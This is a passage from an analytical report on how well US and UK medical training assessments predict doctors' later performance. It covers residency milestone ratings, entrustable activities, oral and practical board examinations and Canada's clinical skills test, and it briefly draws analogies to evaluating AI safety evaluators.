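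Ferguson, Becker and colleagues examined the ratings of 7,581 residents in 328 programmes for medical knowledge and for learning from practice in *Investigating Program Differences in ACGME General Surgery Milestone 2.0 Ratings*. Differences between programmes accounted for between a third and two thirds of the variation in ratings. Up to 36% of programmes, which tended to be small, gave their residents uniform ratings, most often ones that matched the year of training. When a programme gives every fourth-year resident the same score, the score shows only how long they have been in training.

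Some of the variation in ratings between programmes could reflect real differences in how well they train surgeons. Researchers cannot tell good training from generous marking using the ratings alone. They also need to know what happens to the graduates' patients.

### Obstetricians and the programmes that trained them

*Evaluating Residency Programs by Whether They Produce Good Doctors* (Asch, 2009) summarises the best-known attempt, a study of childbirth that Asch and colleagues at three universities published in *JAMA* the same year. They collected hospital records of 4.9 million deliveries in Florida and New York between 1992 and 2007. The 4,124 obstetricians who performed them had trained in 107 programmes, 43% of those then accredited. For each delivery, the researchers recorded whether the mother had a major complication, such as a severe tear, haemorrhage or infection.

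The researchers divided the programmes into fifths by the complication rates of their graduates' patients. After adjustment, 10.3% of women whose obstetrician trained in the best fifth of programmes had a major complication, compared with 13.6% of women whose obstetrician trained in the worst fifth. The difference of 3.3 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 3.8), or 33 women per thousand, is large for a difference between fully trained specialists. It isn't comparable with the three deaths per thousand in the study of hospitalists, because most complications are much less serious than a death.

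All these programmes were accredited. Accreditation may have kept worse programmes out, but the accredited ones still varied a lot. Accrediting the organisations that evaluate AI systems could have the same limit.

The study's design probably makes the gap look larger than it is, because the researchers used the same complications to rank programmes and to compare the ranked groups. Suppose programmes made no difference and obstetricians' true complication rates had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With an average of 39 graduates per programme in the study, programme averages would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about half a point. The average complication rate in the best fifth of programmes would then be about 1.3 points lower than in the worst fifth. A statistical model that pulls small programmes' rates towards the overall average can reduce this exaggeration.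 Ranking programmes by half of their graduates and comparing the other half would be more convincing, and closer to what a hospital does when it hires a new graduate based on how earlier ones performed.

Asch points out that programmes whose graduates had low rates of one complication also had low rates of others. This makes it unlikely that the ranking reflects random variation among individual births. It is weaker evidence against chance differences in which doctors trained where, because one obstetrician with poor technique can raise a programme's rates of several complications.

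Few other studies have compared practising doctors by where they trained. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* included 97 studies, and only the obstetric study made this comparison. *Using patient outcomes to assess surgical residency program performance* (Mathias, 2015) summarises a later study of general surgery, which found fewer adverse events among patients of surgeons from programmes in the top third.

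### Good training or good applicants

Popular programmes can choose among many applicants, and talented residents might become good obstetricians wherever they trained. Asch's team tried to separate the effects of selection and training by adjusting for licensing examination scores, which mostly date from around the start of residency and so cannot reflect much of the training. Complete scores were available for 74% of the doctors. The adjustment left the ranking of programmes almost unchanged.

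A rough calculation also suggests that test scores cannot explain the gap. In the Pennsylvania reanalysis by Abulela and colleagues, a licensing score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death. If scores predicted complications of childbirth equally well, residents at the best programmes would have to score about five standard deviations higher on average than those at the worst to produce a difference this large, and no real group of programmes differs that much.

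However, this rules out only selection on what the licensing examination measures. Programmes also read references and interview applicants, and they may pick people who are calmer or better with their hands. Asch acknowledges that the scores may fail to capture clinical ability, but also suggests that residents may learn more of what matters during residency than in medical school. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

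An accreditor has reason to care whether the best programmes train doctors better or attract better applicants. Patients don't, as Asch says, and neither does a hospital that is hiring. If the training is better, ACGME could require other programmes to copy it, but copying the curriculum would achieve little if the best programmes mostly attract better people. Randomly assigning applicants to programmes would settle the question, but applicants would be very unlikely to accept it. A more realistic study would follow programmes that changed their training while continuing to attract similar applicants.

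Another possible explanation is where the graduates worked. Graduates of strong programmes may have taken jobs at hospitals with better nurses and anaesthetists. The researchers adjusted for whether the hospital where a woman gave birth had its own obstetrics residency but, unlike Gray and colleagues, did not adjust for each hospital.

### Whether early differences last

A gap between new doctors would matter less if experience soon closed it. Epstein, Nicholson and Asch (2013), in *The Production of and Market for New Physicians' Skill*, followed 1,864 new obstetricians through two million deliveries. They grouped the doctors by their own complication rates in the first year of practice, not by training programme, so the study shows how long differences between individual doctors last.

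On average, complication rates fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of practice. But 15 years later, doctors who started in the best quarter still had lower rates than those who started in the worst. Of the doctors who began in the best or worst quarter, 51% were in the same quarter in their second year and 37% in their sixth, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Choosing a doctor from the best starting quarter over one from the worst would reduce a woman's risk of complications by an estimated 5.4 percentage points, compared with an estimated 2.9 for choosing a doctor with 17 years of experience over one with a single year.

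The first-year record reflects the hospital as well as the doctor, and most of these obstetricians never changed hospitals. When Epstein and colleagues gave each doctor's first hospital its own baseline, those hospitals accounted for 58% to 76% of the variation the model explained, and the doctor's first-year record for only 2% to 11%. This may understate the doctor's share, because good doctors may choose good hospitals and then help to make them good. When the researchers instead used the hospital's complication rate from the year before the doctor arrived, the hospital and the doctor's first year mattered about equally.

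So early differences last, but an employer who hires the doctor gets only part of the advantage, and the rest stays with the old hospital.

### Surgeons' ratings and their patients

If early differences between doctors persist, a supervisor who has watched a resident for years should be able to predict some of them. Kendrick and colleagues (2023) tested this in general surgery by linking the final-year residency milestone ratings of 701 surgeons to 12,400 later operations on Medicare patients, according to Papers Podcast's *The mystery of the missing milestone outcomes*. They counted 440 of the surgeons, or 63%, as "proficient".

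The ratings did not predict complications or deaths. Within 30 days, 23% of patients whose surgeons had been rated proficient had a complication, compared with 22% of the other surgeons' patients. In both groups, 9% had a severe complication and 5% died. Ratings of technical skill, professionalism and leadership, examined separately, did not predict these outcomes either.

The study was too small to show that the ratings have no predictive value. Each surgeon contributed about 18 operations and, on average, fewer than one death. The 95% interval for the relative risk of death was 0.88 to 1.30, so the study could have missed an effect as large as the 8% reduction that Gray and colleagues found for examination scores. The interval for complications of any kind was narrower, from 0.88 to 1.08, which leaves a smaller range of possible effects.

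Smith and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They studied 4,213 repairs of the aorta, the body's main artery, by 327 vascular surgeons who had recently finished training. In these repairs, the surgeon works through a blood vessel instead of opening the abdomen. Before the analysis, experts chose the 15 ratings, out of 31, that were most relevant to this operation. The researchers then measured how far each surgeon's average rating was above or below their programme's average, which removes the effect of generous or strict marking.

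The result depended on the programme. The table shows how the odds of a major complication differed for surgeons rated one point above their programme's average. A figure below 1 means lower odds.

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio per extra point (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.95) |
| 3.75 | 0.68 (0.44 to 1.03) |
| 4.00 | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.29) |
| 4.25 | 1.24 (0.77 to 2.00) |

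Highly rated surgeons had clearly fewer complications only if they came from programmes with low average ratings. Smith and colleagues suggest that such programmes may guard against grade inflation and use more of the scale. This is plausible, but few programmes have low averages. The average across programmes was 3.97, and three quarters of them averaged 3.77 or more. At a typical programme, the study found no reliable link between a surgeon's rating and complications. A one-point difference in rating is large, about three times the standard deviation of surgeons' ratings around their programme's average.

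The headline of ACGME's 2024 announcement, *Study Shows Correlation Between Milestone Ratings and Patient Outcomes*, therefore overstates the findings. According to the announcement, the paper's eight authors include an ACGME board member, one of its senior scientists and a former research chief.

Wirtalla and colleagues used machine learning to search 120 features of the ratings of 278 general surgeons. According to the summary in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice*, some individual ratings from the fourth year of the five-year residency were associated with later patient deaths and complications. Because the search covered so many features and so few surgeons, these ratings need testing on new graduates before anyone relies on them.

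Milestones have done better at predicting how patients feel about a doctor. In the patient survey study, which ACGME staff co-wrote, 83% of patients gave the top overall score to new primary care doctors with higher communication ratings, against 80% for those with lower ones. The difference was small but held for every question about the doctor's behaviour. Residents routinely talk to patients in front of their supervisors, so supervisors have plenty of evidence about communication.

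### Why ratings may fail where the training site succeeds

Part of the contrast is statistical, because milestone ratings had to pass a harder test than programme names did. The obstetric study had about 46,000 deliveries for each programme, enough to average out most of the luck in individual births, while Kendrick's team had 18 operations for each surgeon. The obstetric researchers also ranked the programmes after seeing what happened to the patients, whereas supervisors had to rate surgeons beforehand.

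Committees probably make this problem worse by comparing residents with their classmates. Their ratings then leave out differences in skill between programmes, which may be much of the real difference. The average resident at an excellent programme gets the same rating as the average resident at a poor one.

Supervisors are also reluctant to fail trainees. After giving a low rating, they usually have to document the problem, arrange extra training and keep working with a resident who resents it. If the resident leaves, colleagues have to cover the shifts. Waiting another six months is easier, and by then the resident may have improved or graduated. The vascular surgeons' ratings are consistent with this reluctance. Half of them lay between 3.77 and 4.30, close to level 4, which marks readiness for unsupervised practice. Researchers often use ratings from six months before graduation because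 final ratings tend to be more lenient. The patient survey paper suggests that some programme directors may mistake level 4, a recommended goal, for a graduation requirement.

The bunching could also mean that nearly everyone is ready by then, but ratings vary more when supervisors rate one operation at a time. MDedge reported a study of ratings from 2015 and 2016 in which residents in their last six months met the standard for competence in 96% of appendectomies but only 71% of partial colectomies (removal of part of the large bowel). An overall rating near 4 would not show that difference.

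Shared responsibility also makes residents harder to judge. A good supervisor steps in before a resident's mistake harms the patient, so the performance the committee sees is partly the supervisor's. The systematic review found that residents' patients mostly did about as well as those of senior doctors when supervision was adequate. Because the residents were supervised, these outcomes are weak evidence of what they could do alone.

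### Rating one task at a time

Surgery's main response is the entrustable professional activity (EPA), a unit of work that a supervisor can watch from start to finish, such as treating a patient with gallbladder disease. The American Board of Surgery's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* describes the old system as relying on surrogates for competence (case logs, programme directors' attestations and test performance), with results "questionably worthy of the public trust". The board introduced 18 EPAs for general surgery in July 2023.

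After watching a resident, the supervisor opens a mobile app and chooses one of four levels: limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision or practice ready. The level indicates how much supervision they would give the resident next time, based on what they just saw. Senior surgeons already make this decision every day, and they have a personal stake in getting it right. They probably find it easier to answer honestly than whether a resident's medical knowledge merits a 3.5 or a 4.

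Other specialties use supervision levels differently. In the paediatric programmes that *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* examined, competency committees assigned the levels twice a year, which may bring back the committees' habit of comparing residents with their peers.

Surgeons have used the board's app unevenly. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) counted 134,894 assessments in the first year, including many that residents completed themselves. Supervisors using the app completed between one and 1,525 assessments per institution. They recorded 10,770 for gallbladder disease and 131 for severe pancreatitis, which is rarer and more dangerous. So a resident may have many ratings for routine work but none for the emergencies where poor judgement does the most harm.

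In *The Path to Independence*, Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of data with 186,242 assessments of 9,966 residents, about 19 per resident or roughly one for each activity. By the third year of training, 65% of residents with at least two ratings for appendicitis surgery had an average rating of indirect supervision or better. For colon disease, most residents reached that level only in the fourth year. Two of the paper's authors work for the American Board of Surgery.

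Valid ratings should rise with training, but such a rise is weak evidence of validity because supervisors usually know each resident's year and could produce the same pattern by simply giving more senior residents higher marks. These studies do not follow the residents' later patients, so they cannot show whether entrustment ratings predict outcomes better than milestones do. The board plans to require the assessments from residents who apply for certification in 2028.

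## US oral and practical examinations: what they add to written tests

Supervisors' ratings are hard to compare because each residency programme applies the scale in its own way. Oral and practical examinations also depend on experts' judgement, but a board chooses the examiners, gives candidates similar cases and can correct for strict marking. These examinations cost much more than a multiple-choice test, so a board needs evidence that they measure something the written test does not. Some evidence supports this for communication and for surgeons' manual skill. The main evidence for oral examinations comes from anaesthesia and is weaker than it looks.

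### Written papers, oral cases and simulated encounters

In 2017, 14 of the 24 main US specialty boards held both a written and an oral examination. Candidates must pass the written examination first. In the oral, examiners describe a patient and ask what the candidate would do. Some boards invent the cases and others take them from the candidate's own practice, according to *Variation in Oral Board Examination Accommodations Among Specialties*. The American Board of Orthopaedic Surgery admits candidates to its oral only after reviewing a list of every operation they performed over six months, which must include at least 35 operations, according to *The case for decreased surgeon-reported complications due to surgical volume*.

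General surgeons also take a written and then an oral examination, and the oral seems harder to pass. *US Medical Licensing Exam Performance and American Board of Surgery* followed doctors whom 22 surgical programmes had ranked among their top applicants in 2011. At the first attempt, 96% passed the written examination and 86% passed the oral.

The American Board of Anesthesiology sets two written papers, BASIC and ADVANCED, followed by a two-part APPLIED examination. One part is an oral on clinical cases, which tests whether candidates show sound judgement, handle complications, adapt when a patient's condition changes and explain themselves clearly. The other is an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners score candidates on a series of simulated encounters. *First-Year Results of the American Board of Anesthesiology's Objective Structured Clinical Examination*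 (2020) reports that the board was the first in the US to add an OSCE to initial certification, in 2018.

Medical educators often describe these stages with a pyramid that George Miller proposed in 1990. A written test measures whether a doctor "knows", an oral exam whether the doctor "knows how", and an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) whether the doctor "shows how". The top level is what the doctor does in ordinary practice, which no examination measures.

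### Training examiners and correcting for strict ones

Two examiners can give the same performance different marks, but training and checklists reduce the difference. In Step 2 Clinical Skills, a practical test that US medical students took until 2020, trained doctors marked the candidates' written notes, and the actors who played the patients filled in a checklist for each case, according to *Making the grade*.

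Some examiners remain stricter than others even after training, so the anaesthesia board also adjusts the scores of its oral. *The American Board of Anesthesiology’s Standardized Oral Examination for Initial Board Certification* names the method as a many-facet Rasch model, which allows for both the examiner's severity and the difficulty of the task. In its simplest form, where an examiner either passes or fails an answer, the model is

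log(P / (1 − P)) = ability − task difficulty − examiner severity,

where P is the probability of a pass. Take a candidate with an ability of 1 and a task with a difficulty of 0. A lenient examiner, with a severity of −0.5, passes this candidate 82% of the time, and a strict one, with a severity of 0.5, only 62% of the time. Scales with more than two marks need an extra term for each step up the scale.

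The model estimates an examiner's severity by comparing their marks with those of colleagues who graded the same candidates. If the examiner's marks are consistently lower, the model counts the difference as severity and raises those candidates' scores. This works only if the board mixes its examiners enough to link them all. The model in this form also assumes that an examiner is always equally strict, so it can't correct for one who marks harshly only when tired, or only when a candidate has a foreign accent. A board that uses it still has to train and monitor its examiners.

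### Anaesthetists and later licence actions

Staff and directors of the American Board of Anesthesiology, with a colleague from the Federation of State Medical Boards, tested whether the oral examination adds anything to the written one, in a study the board funded. They followed 49,278 doctors who began anaesthesia training between 1971 and 2011. By May 2014, state medical boards had sanctioned 2,142 of them, half of whom had lost their licence or its privileges. The board had not yet introduced its OSCE, so the results concern only the written and oral examinations.

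| Examination record | Doctors | Licence actions per 1,000 doctors per year | Adjusted risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both at the first attempt | 28,300 | 1.65 | 1 (reference) |
| Passed both, repeated only the oral | 5,026 | 1.97 | 1.19 (1.01 to 1.40) |
| Passed both, repeated only the written | 5,371 | 2.26 | 1.41 (1.23 to 1.63) |
| Passed both, repeated both | 2,991 | 2.44 | 1.59 (1.35 to 1.88) |
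| Passed only the written | 1,842 | 5.27 | 3.51 (2.87 to 4.29) |
| Passed neither | 3,036 | 5.42 | 3.60 (3.14 to 4.13) |
| Left training early | 2,712 | 7.82 | 5.43 (4.73 to 6.23) |

Doctors who passed only the written examination had about the same risk as those who passed neither, and more than three times the risk of those who passed both at the first attempt. The researchers concluded that the oral examination assesses something important that the written one does not fully capture. The board now cites the result as evidence that its oral examination is valid.

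Results for doctors who had to repeat an examination make this conclusion doubtful. Failing the oral once carried a slightly lower risk of licence action than failing the written paper once (1.19 against 1.41, though the intervals overlap). If the oral were especially good at detecting whatever leads to licence actions, failing it once should carry the higher risk. Risk was much higher among doctors who never passed the oral than among those who eventually did, but a doctor can fail to finish for reasons that have little to do with clinical judgement.

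A licence action can itself keep a doctor from passing the oral, because boards generally require candidates to hold an unrestricted licence. The timing suggests that this explains part of the difference between doctors who passed both examinations and those who passed only the written one. In the first five years after starting anaesthesia training, most of which are spent in residency, about 30 in every thousand men who passed only the written examination had a licence action, against five in every thousand who passed both at the first attempt, a sixfold difference. Between the tenth year and the thirtieth, the figures were about 89 and 45. That twofold difference is still substantial, and an early loss of licence cannot easily account for it.

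Addiction might explain a link between oral examination results and later action against a doctor's licence. Substance use was the most common recorded reason for losing a licence in this group, and a resident with a drug problem is more likely both to abandon the examinations and to face a regulator later. The oral would then predict licence actions even if its examiners noticed nothing about the candidate's judgement.

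Supervisors' reports also predicted licence actions. Of the roughly 21,600 doctors with training records, about a tenth had at least one unsatisfactory report from residency. After adjustment for examination results, their risk of a licence action was about three times that of the others. This fits poorly with the weak record of milestone ratings, but an unsatisfactory report is a much clearer criticism than a rating of 3.5 instead of 4. Some supervisors may also have been reporting the same conduct that a regulator later punished.

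### Surgeons and emergency doctors

The pattern is similar in surgery. *Association Between American Board of Surgery Initial Certification and Risk* (2020) covered 44,290 surgeons who first attempted certification between 1976 and 2017. Those who failed to become certified received 2.49 severe licence actions per 1,000 surgeons per year (interval 2.13 to 2.85), compared with 0.77 (0.71 to 0.83) for certified surgeons. If those rates held for 30 years, about 7% of the uncertified surgeons and 2% of the certified ones would have a severe action. Surgeons who got further through the examinations and repeated fewer of them had lower rates.

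*Association between American Board of Emergency Medicine* reports rates of 0.52 for doctors who passed both the written and oral exams on the first attempt, 1.02 for those who needed more attempts, and 1.88 for those who never passed. The last figure is based on only 23 doctors.

Both results show that people who complete certification get into less trouble, but neither separates the oral from the written examination as directly as the anaesthesia study was meant to. The difference could be due to what the examinations test, the persistence needed to finish, or the better jobs that certificates bring.

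### Licence actions as a yardstick

Researchers like licence actions because the records are nearly complete. The Federation of State Medical Boards collects them from every state, so doctors who move are still counted. The actions are also serious, at least when a doctor loses the right to practise.

But licence actions are weak evidence about ordinary competence. Among the anaesthetists who lost their licence or its privileges, regulators cited substance use in 31% of cases, a breach of licensing rules in 23%, malpractice in 22% and unprofessional conduct in 17%. A case can have several reasons, and in about a third the regulator recorded none. Some cases recorded as licensing breaches were sanctions that one state had copied from another, and others were failures to disclose information. Anaesthetists handle addictive drugs every day, so substance use may account for a larger share of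 their cases than in other specialties.

The other problem is that licence actions are rare. Nearly two thirds of the sanctioned anaesthetists had passed both examinations, because most anaesthetists pass both. Among those who had passed only the written one, about 94% had no licence action by the end of the study. A hospital that rejected everyone in this group would turn away about 15 doctors for each one whom a regulator later sanctioned. Licence actions also don't distinguish an excellent anaesthetist from a barely adequate one who is never sanctioned.

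According to *The Effect of State Medical Board Action on ABMS Specialty Board Certification*, doctors often lose their board certificate because a state has disciplined them. A study that looked only at who holds a certificate today would therefore find that certified doctors have cleaner records even if the examinations predicted nothing. The anaesthesia and surgery studies avoid this error by grouping doctors according to whether they originally passed the examinations.

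Patient outcomes would be a better test of an anaesthetist's skill, but the evidence is limited. Among Medicare patients having general or orthopaedic surgery, the risk of death within 30 days was about 15% higher when a mid-career anaesthetist lacked certification. This difference can't be attributed to the oral examination, because certification also requires a written one and uncertified anaesthetists may work in weaker hospitals.

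### Rating surgeons at work

None of these examinations involves watching a surgeon operate. In a study by Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), twenty weight-loss surgeons in Michigan each chose one video of themselves doing a gastric bypass through small incisions. At least ten other surgeons rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with complications recorded in a register of 10,343 patients, which outside auditors had checked.

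The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8, a wide spread for practising specialists, especially as they presumably did not send in their worst work.

| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter of surgeons | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Another operation needed | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission to hospital | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

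The gap in complications is 93 patients per thousand, nearly three times the gap of 33 per thousand between the best and worst obstetrics programmes. The comparison is also more trustworthy than the obstetric one, because the Michigan raters saw only the videos, not the complication rates.

The study included only twenty surgeons, five in each quarter, so one bad surgeon could change a quarter's average a lot. All twenty were volunteers in a programme for improving their results. According to *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016), the top-rated surgeons also did more weight-loss operations, about 240 a year against 105 for the lowest-rated. Practice probably improves skill, but a busy surgeon may also have a more experienced team and better aftercare, which may explain some of the gap in results.

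Varban and colleagues found that the same ratings did not predict complications after sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation, in which the surgeon removes much of the stomach. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter, though the top-rated surgeons were still faster. In *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy*, peers rated videos of the sleeve operation itself. Skill again had no significant effect on complications overall, although top-rated surgeons had less bleeding and fewer repeat operations. The sleeve operation may leave more room for error, so that differences in skill matter less. That would be a simpler explanation of both results than Varban and colleagues' suggestion that skill is specific to a particular operation.

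*Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) found that the ratings were unrelated to patients' weight loss, or to most other outcomes, a year after surgery. Skilled surgery prevents early complications, but weight loss probably depends more on the patient.

Some evidence suggests that the original finding extends to other kinds of surgery, although a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), had warned that it might not. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, lists a study of 171 bowel operations in which 8.7% of patients had complications if their surgeon's two videos had earned a pass, compared with 25% if the videos had not.

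So colleagues who grade an operation without knowing who performed it can see differences in skill that a certificate doesn't show, at least when the operation is difficult. The same approach would be easy to try with AI safety evaluators, who could submit a finished evaluation for blind grading. The sleeve gastrectomy results are a reason to have them submit more than one kind of evaluation.

### Canada's clinical skills test and patients' complaints

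Practical tests can also measure how doctors talk to patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) studied 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills test between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. The test was an OSCE with 20 cases, in which trained doctors watched each candidate take a history from an actor or examine the actor, and scored the encounter with a checklist. In three or four cases they also scored communication, for example when the patient was refusing treatment for a terminal illness. Candidates lost marks for being condescending or ignoring what the patient said.

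Regulators in the two provinces investigate every written complaint. By 2005 they had upheld 696 against these doctors, and 17% of the doctors had at least one. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training, a communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 38% more complaints (interval 18% to 61%).

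The true relationship between communication skill and complaints is probably stronger, because three or four cases are too few to measure communication well. The score's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between candidates, averaged only 0.41. If the rest is random error, as is usually assumed, a true difference of two standard deviations would go with about 65% more complaints. The Medical Council of Canada, which runs the test, has since added more communication cases. Tamblyn and colleagues estimated that a fair pass-or-fail decision needs about 10 to 14 cases.

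In the other parts of the practical test, scores for taking histories and examining patients and scores for problem solving had no relation to complaints, even complaints about the quality of care. One part of the written examination predicted complaints at least as well as the communication score did. It presented 36 to 40 clinical problems and asked only about the decisions where a mistake would harm the patient. A score two standard deviations lower on these questions was associated with 51% more complaints, compared with 25% more for ordinary multiple-choice questions.

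This suggests that what a test covers matters more than whether it is practical. Candidates earn points on a long checklist by asking every routine question, while the written problems focused on the points where doctors go wrong. But even with the written decision-making score held constant, doctors in the bottom quarter for communication accounted for an additional 9% of all upheld complaints.

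Range restriction was milder than usual in this study because Canada was still phasing the test in, and 52 doctors who never passed it practised anyway. The complaint rate rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no sign of a threshold that would make a natural pass mark. The Medical Council of Canada helped pay for the study and three of its employees were co-authors, but the statisticians who ran the analysis worked at McGill University.

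Complaints are also an imperfect measure of competence. A surgeon who sees more patients has more chances of receiving a complaint. Doctors in Ontario had more than twice the complaint rate of those in Quebec, which may reflect differences between the provinces more than differences between the doctors. Only a tenth of the upheld complaints led to discipline, counselling or more training, and the rest ended in warnings.

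### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

The US added a similar test, Step 2 Clinical Skills, to its licensing examination in 2004. Candidates saw 12 simulated patients in a day and had to pass clinical work, communication and spoken English separately. *Perceived Utility of the USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Examination* reports growing evidence that the results predicted doctors' later clinical skills. More than three quarters of residency programmes considered whether applicants had passed.

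Many medical students objected to the cost of the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam. The fee reached $1,300, and there were only six test sites in the country, so many also had to pay for flights and hotels. *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that 95% of candidates from US and Canadian medical schools passed at the first attempt in 2019. *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* (Lehman and Guercio, 2013) called the exam a poor return on investment, and from 2016 more than 18,500 medical students signed a petition to abolish it.

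The organisers suspended the test in March 2020 because of COVID-19. They planned to bring back an "appreciably better" version within 12 to 18 months, but an online test could not include a physical examination, depended on candidates' internet connections and would not have been much cheaper. They abandoned the plan on 26 January 2021 (USMLE, 2021). In a podcast, USMLE officials cited the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the test's value, and said that no single factor had been decisive (USMLE, 2021).

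Critics of the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam often divided its cost by the number of people it stopped. KevinMD's *The case against the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam* (2019) put the cost at $1 million for each student who failed twice. That figure is about right if every candidate spends $2,000, 5% fail, and those who fail are no more likely than anyone else to fail again. One candidate in 400 then fails twice, at a cost of $800,000 per double failure. But people who fail once are probably weaker than average, and if a fifth of them fail again, the cost falls to $200,000. Counting only double failures also ignores anyone who failed once, practised and became a better doctor.

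The test looks expensive even on generous assumptions, however. Suppose 1,000 candidates spend $2,000 each, and the test fails exactly the 50 worst communicators. If complaints rise with falling scores as they did in Canada, those 50 would have about 1.2 more upheld complaints per 100 years of practice than average doctors, or 18 more in total over 30-year careers. If failing the test brought them all up to the average, candidates would have paid about $110,000 for each complaint avoided, and most of those complaints would have ended in a warning.

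A test's scores can predict performance across the whole range of candidates and the test can still be poor value. Its value depends on how many decisions it changes, how much better the new decisions are and what everyone pays for them. A test that nearly everyone passes changes few decisions. The anaesthesia board's oral changes more, since about a fifth of the doctors who eventually passed both examinations had needed more than one attempt at the oral, but whether the delay made them safer is unknown.

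The calculation leaves out what students learned because they knew the test was coming. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the United States Medical Licensing Examination*, Tsichlis, Del Re and Carmody (2021) reviewed the objections to requiring a clinical skills test but thought the requirement had probably improved some parts of medical education and practice. Toshi Uchida, who directs clinical teaching at Northwestern University, told AAMC that the test had pushed medical schools to take clinical skills more seriously, and he feared that some would now cut back. If so, the 95% of students who passed benefited as well as the 5% who failed, and pass rates could not have measured that benefit.

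Other licensing exams still use computers to test some clinical reasoning and knowledge of communication, and medical schools in Florida have built a shared practical assessment, *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative*. Otherwise, each US school now judges its own students. Rachel Yudkowsky, a medical educator at the University of Illinois, warned that schools can be prone to "failure to fail" their own students. The same reluctance makes residency supervisors' ratings hard to trust.

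## UK specialty training: annual reviews, royal college examinations and the specialist register

The UK has kept the kind of practical examination that US licensing abandoned in 2021. British physicians and general practitioners (GPs) must pass one before they finish training, and a panel reviews their progress every year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which also licenses doctors, then decides whether they may join its specialist or GP register. The UK credential therefore draws on more kinds of evidence than a US board certificate. But British researchers have mostly tested it against later examinations and disciplinary records, and there seem to be no British equivalents of the American studies of patient deaths.

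### From medical school to the register

A UK medical graduate who wants to specialise in respiratory medicine starts with the two-year Foundation Programme, normally six jobs of four months each (UK Foundation Programme, *Rough Guide to the FP Curriculum 2021 (2026 Revision)*, 2026). In the first year the doctor has provisional registration, which is valid only for approved first-year posts (GMC, *Types of registration*). The second year requires full registration. The doctor then trains for about three years in internal medicine and four in respiratory medicine, all under GMC-approved curricula. The GMC approves and checks training programmes in 65 specialties (GMC, *Specialist or GP applications*).

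Throughout these years the trainee collects workplace assessments in an electronic portfolio. A senior colleague watches the trainee examine a patient, or discusses a recent case with them, and fills in a short form. Nurses and other colleagues comment on the trainee's behaviour. Trainees usually choose the case and the assessor, so the portfolio tends to show them at their best. The Michigan surgeons also chose their own videos, but strangers graded the videos.

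A panel reviews each trainee's portfolio once a year in the Annual Review of Competence Progression (ARCP). The UK Foundation Programme's *Annual Review of Competence Progression (ARCP)* says the panel checks the supervisor's recommendation against the evidence and advises the postgraduate dean, who oversees training across a region. For foundation doctors, the possible outcomes in Severn Deanery's *Sign Off and ARCP* include satisfactory completion, extra training time, release from the programme and incomplete evidence.

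A US competency committee belongs to the programme that must keep working with the resident, whereas an ARCP panel answers to a dean who oversees training at many hospitals. That should make it easier for the panel to hold a trainee back. But the panel judges trainees from documents, so it is unlikely to find a weakness that a supervisor was too kind to write down. In 2024, Severn invited only the foundation doctors with adverse outcomes, plus a random sample of at least 10%, to a meeting after the panel's review.

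The future respiratory physician must also pass the MRCP(UK), the membership examination of the three royal colleges of physicians in London, Edinburgh and Glasgow. *Independent Review of the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians 2023 Assessment* (McLachlan, 2025) describes its three parts. Parts 1 and 2 are written papers of 200 multiple-choice questions each, the first on the science behind medicine and the second on diagnosis and treatment. The third part, PACES, is a half-day practical in which candidates see eight real or simulated patients and examiners assess seven skills. Respiratory medicine is one of eleven specialties with a further written examination near the end of training.

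The colleges' joint examining body, the Federation, no longer uses the Angoff method for its written papers. Instead, it repeats questions of known difficulty from earlier papers, which make up perhaps 40% of the total. If candidates do as well as their predecessors on the repeated questions but badly on the new ones, the new ones must be harder, so the Federation lowers the pass mark. This keeps the standard steady between sittings but, as McLachlan points out, does not show that the standard was right in the first place.

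A doctor who completes the programme and passes its examinations receives a Certificate of Completion of Training (CCT) and can join the specialist register. Permanent, fixed-term and honorary consultant posts in the NHS all require a doctor to be on the register. Unlike in the US, the regulator, the GMC, controls both the training and the final credential. The colleges write and mark the examinations, which count only because the GMC has made them part of an approved programme.

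### The portfolio route

Doctors who trained elsewhere can join the same register through the Portfolio Pathway. Until November 2023, the law required them to show that their training, qualifications and experience were equivalent to a CCT in their specialty. They must now show that they have the "knowledge, skills and experience" to practise as a specialist in the UK, according to JCST's *Portfolio Pathway*.

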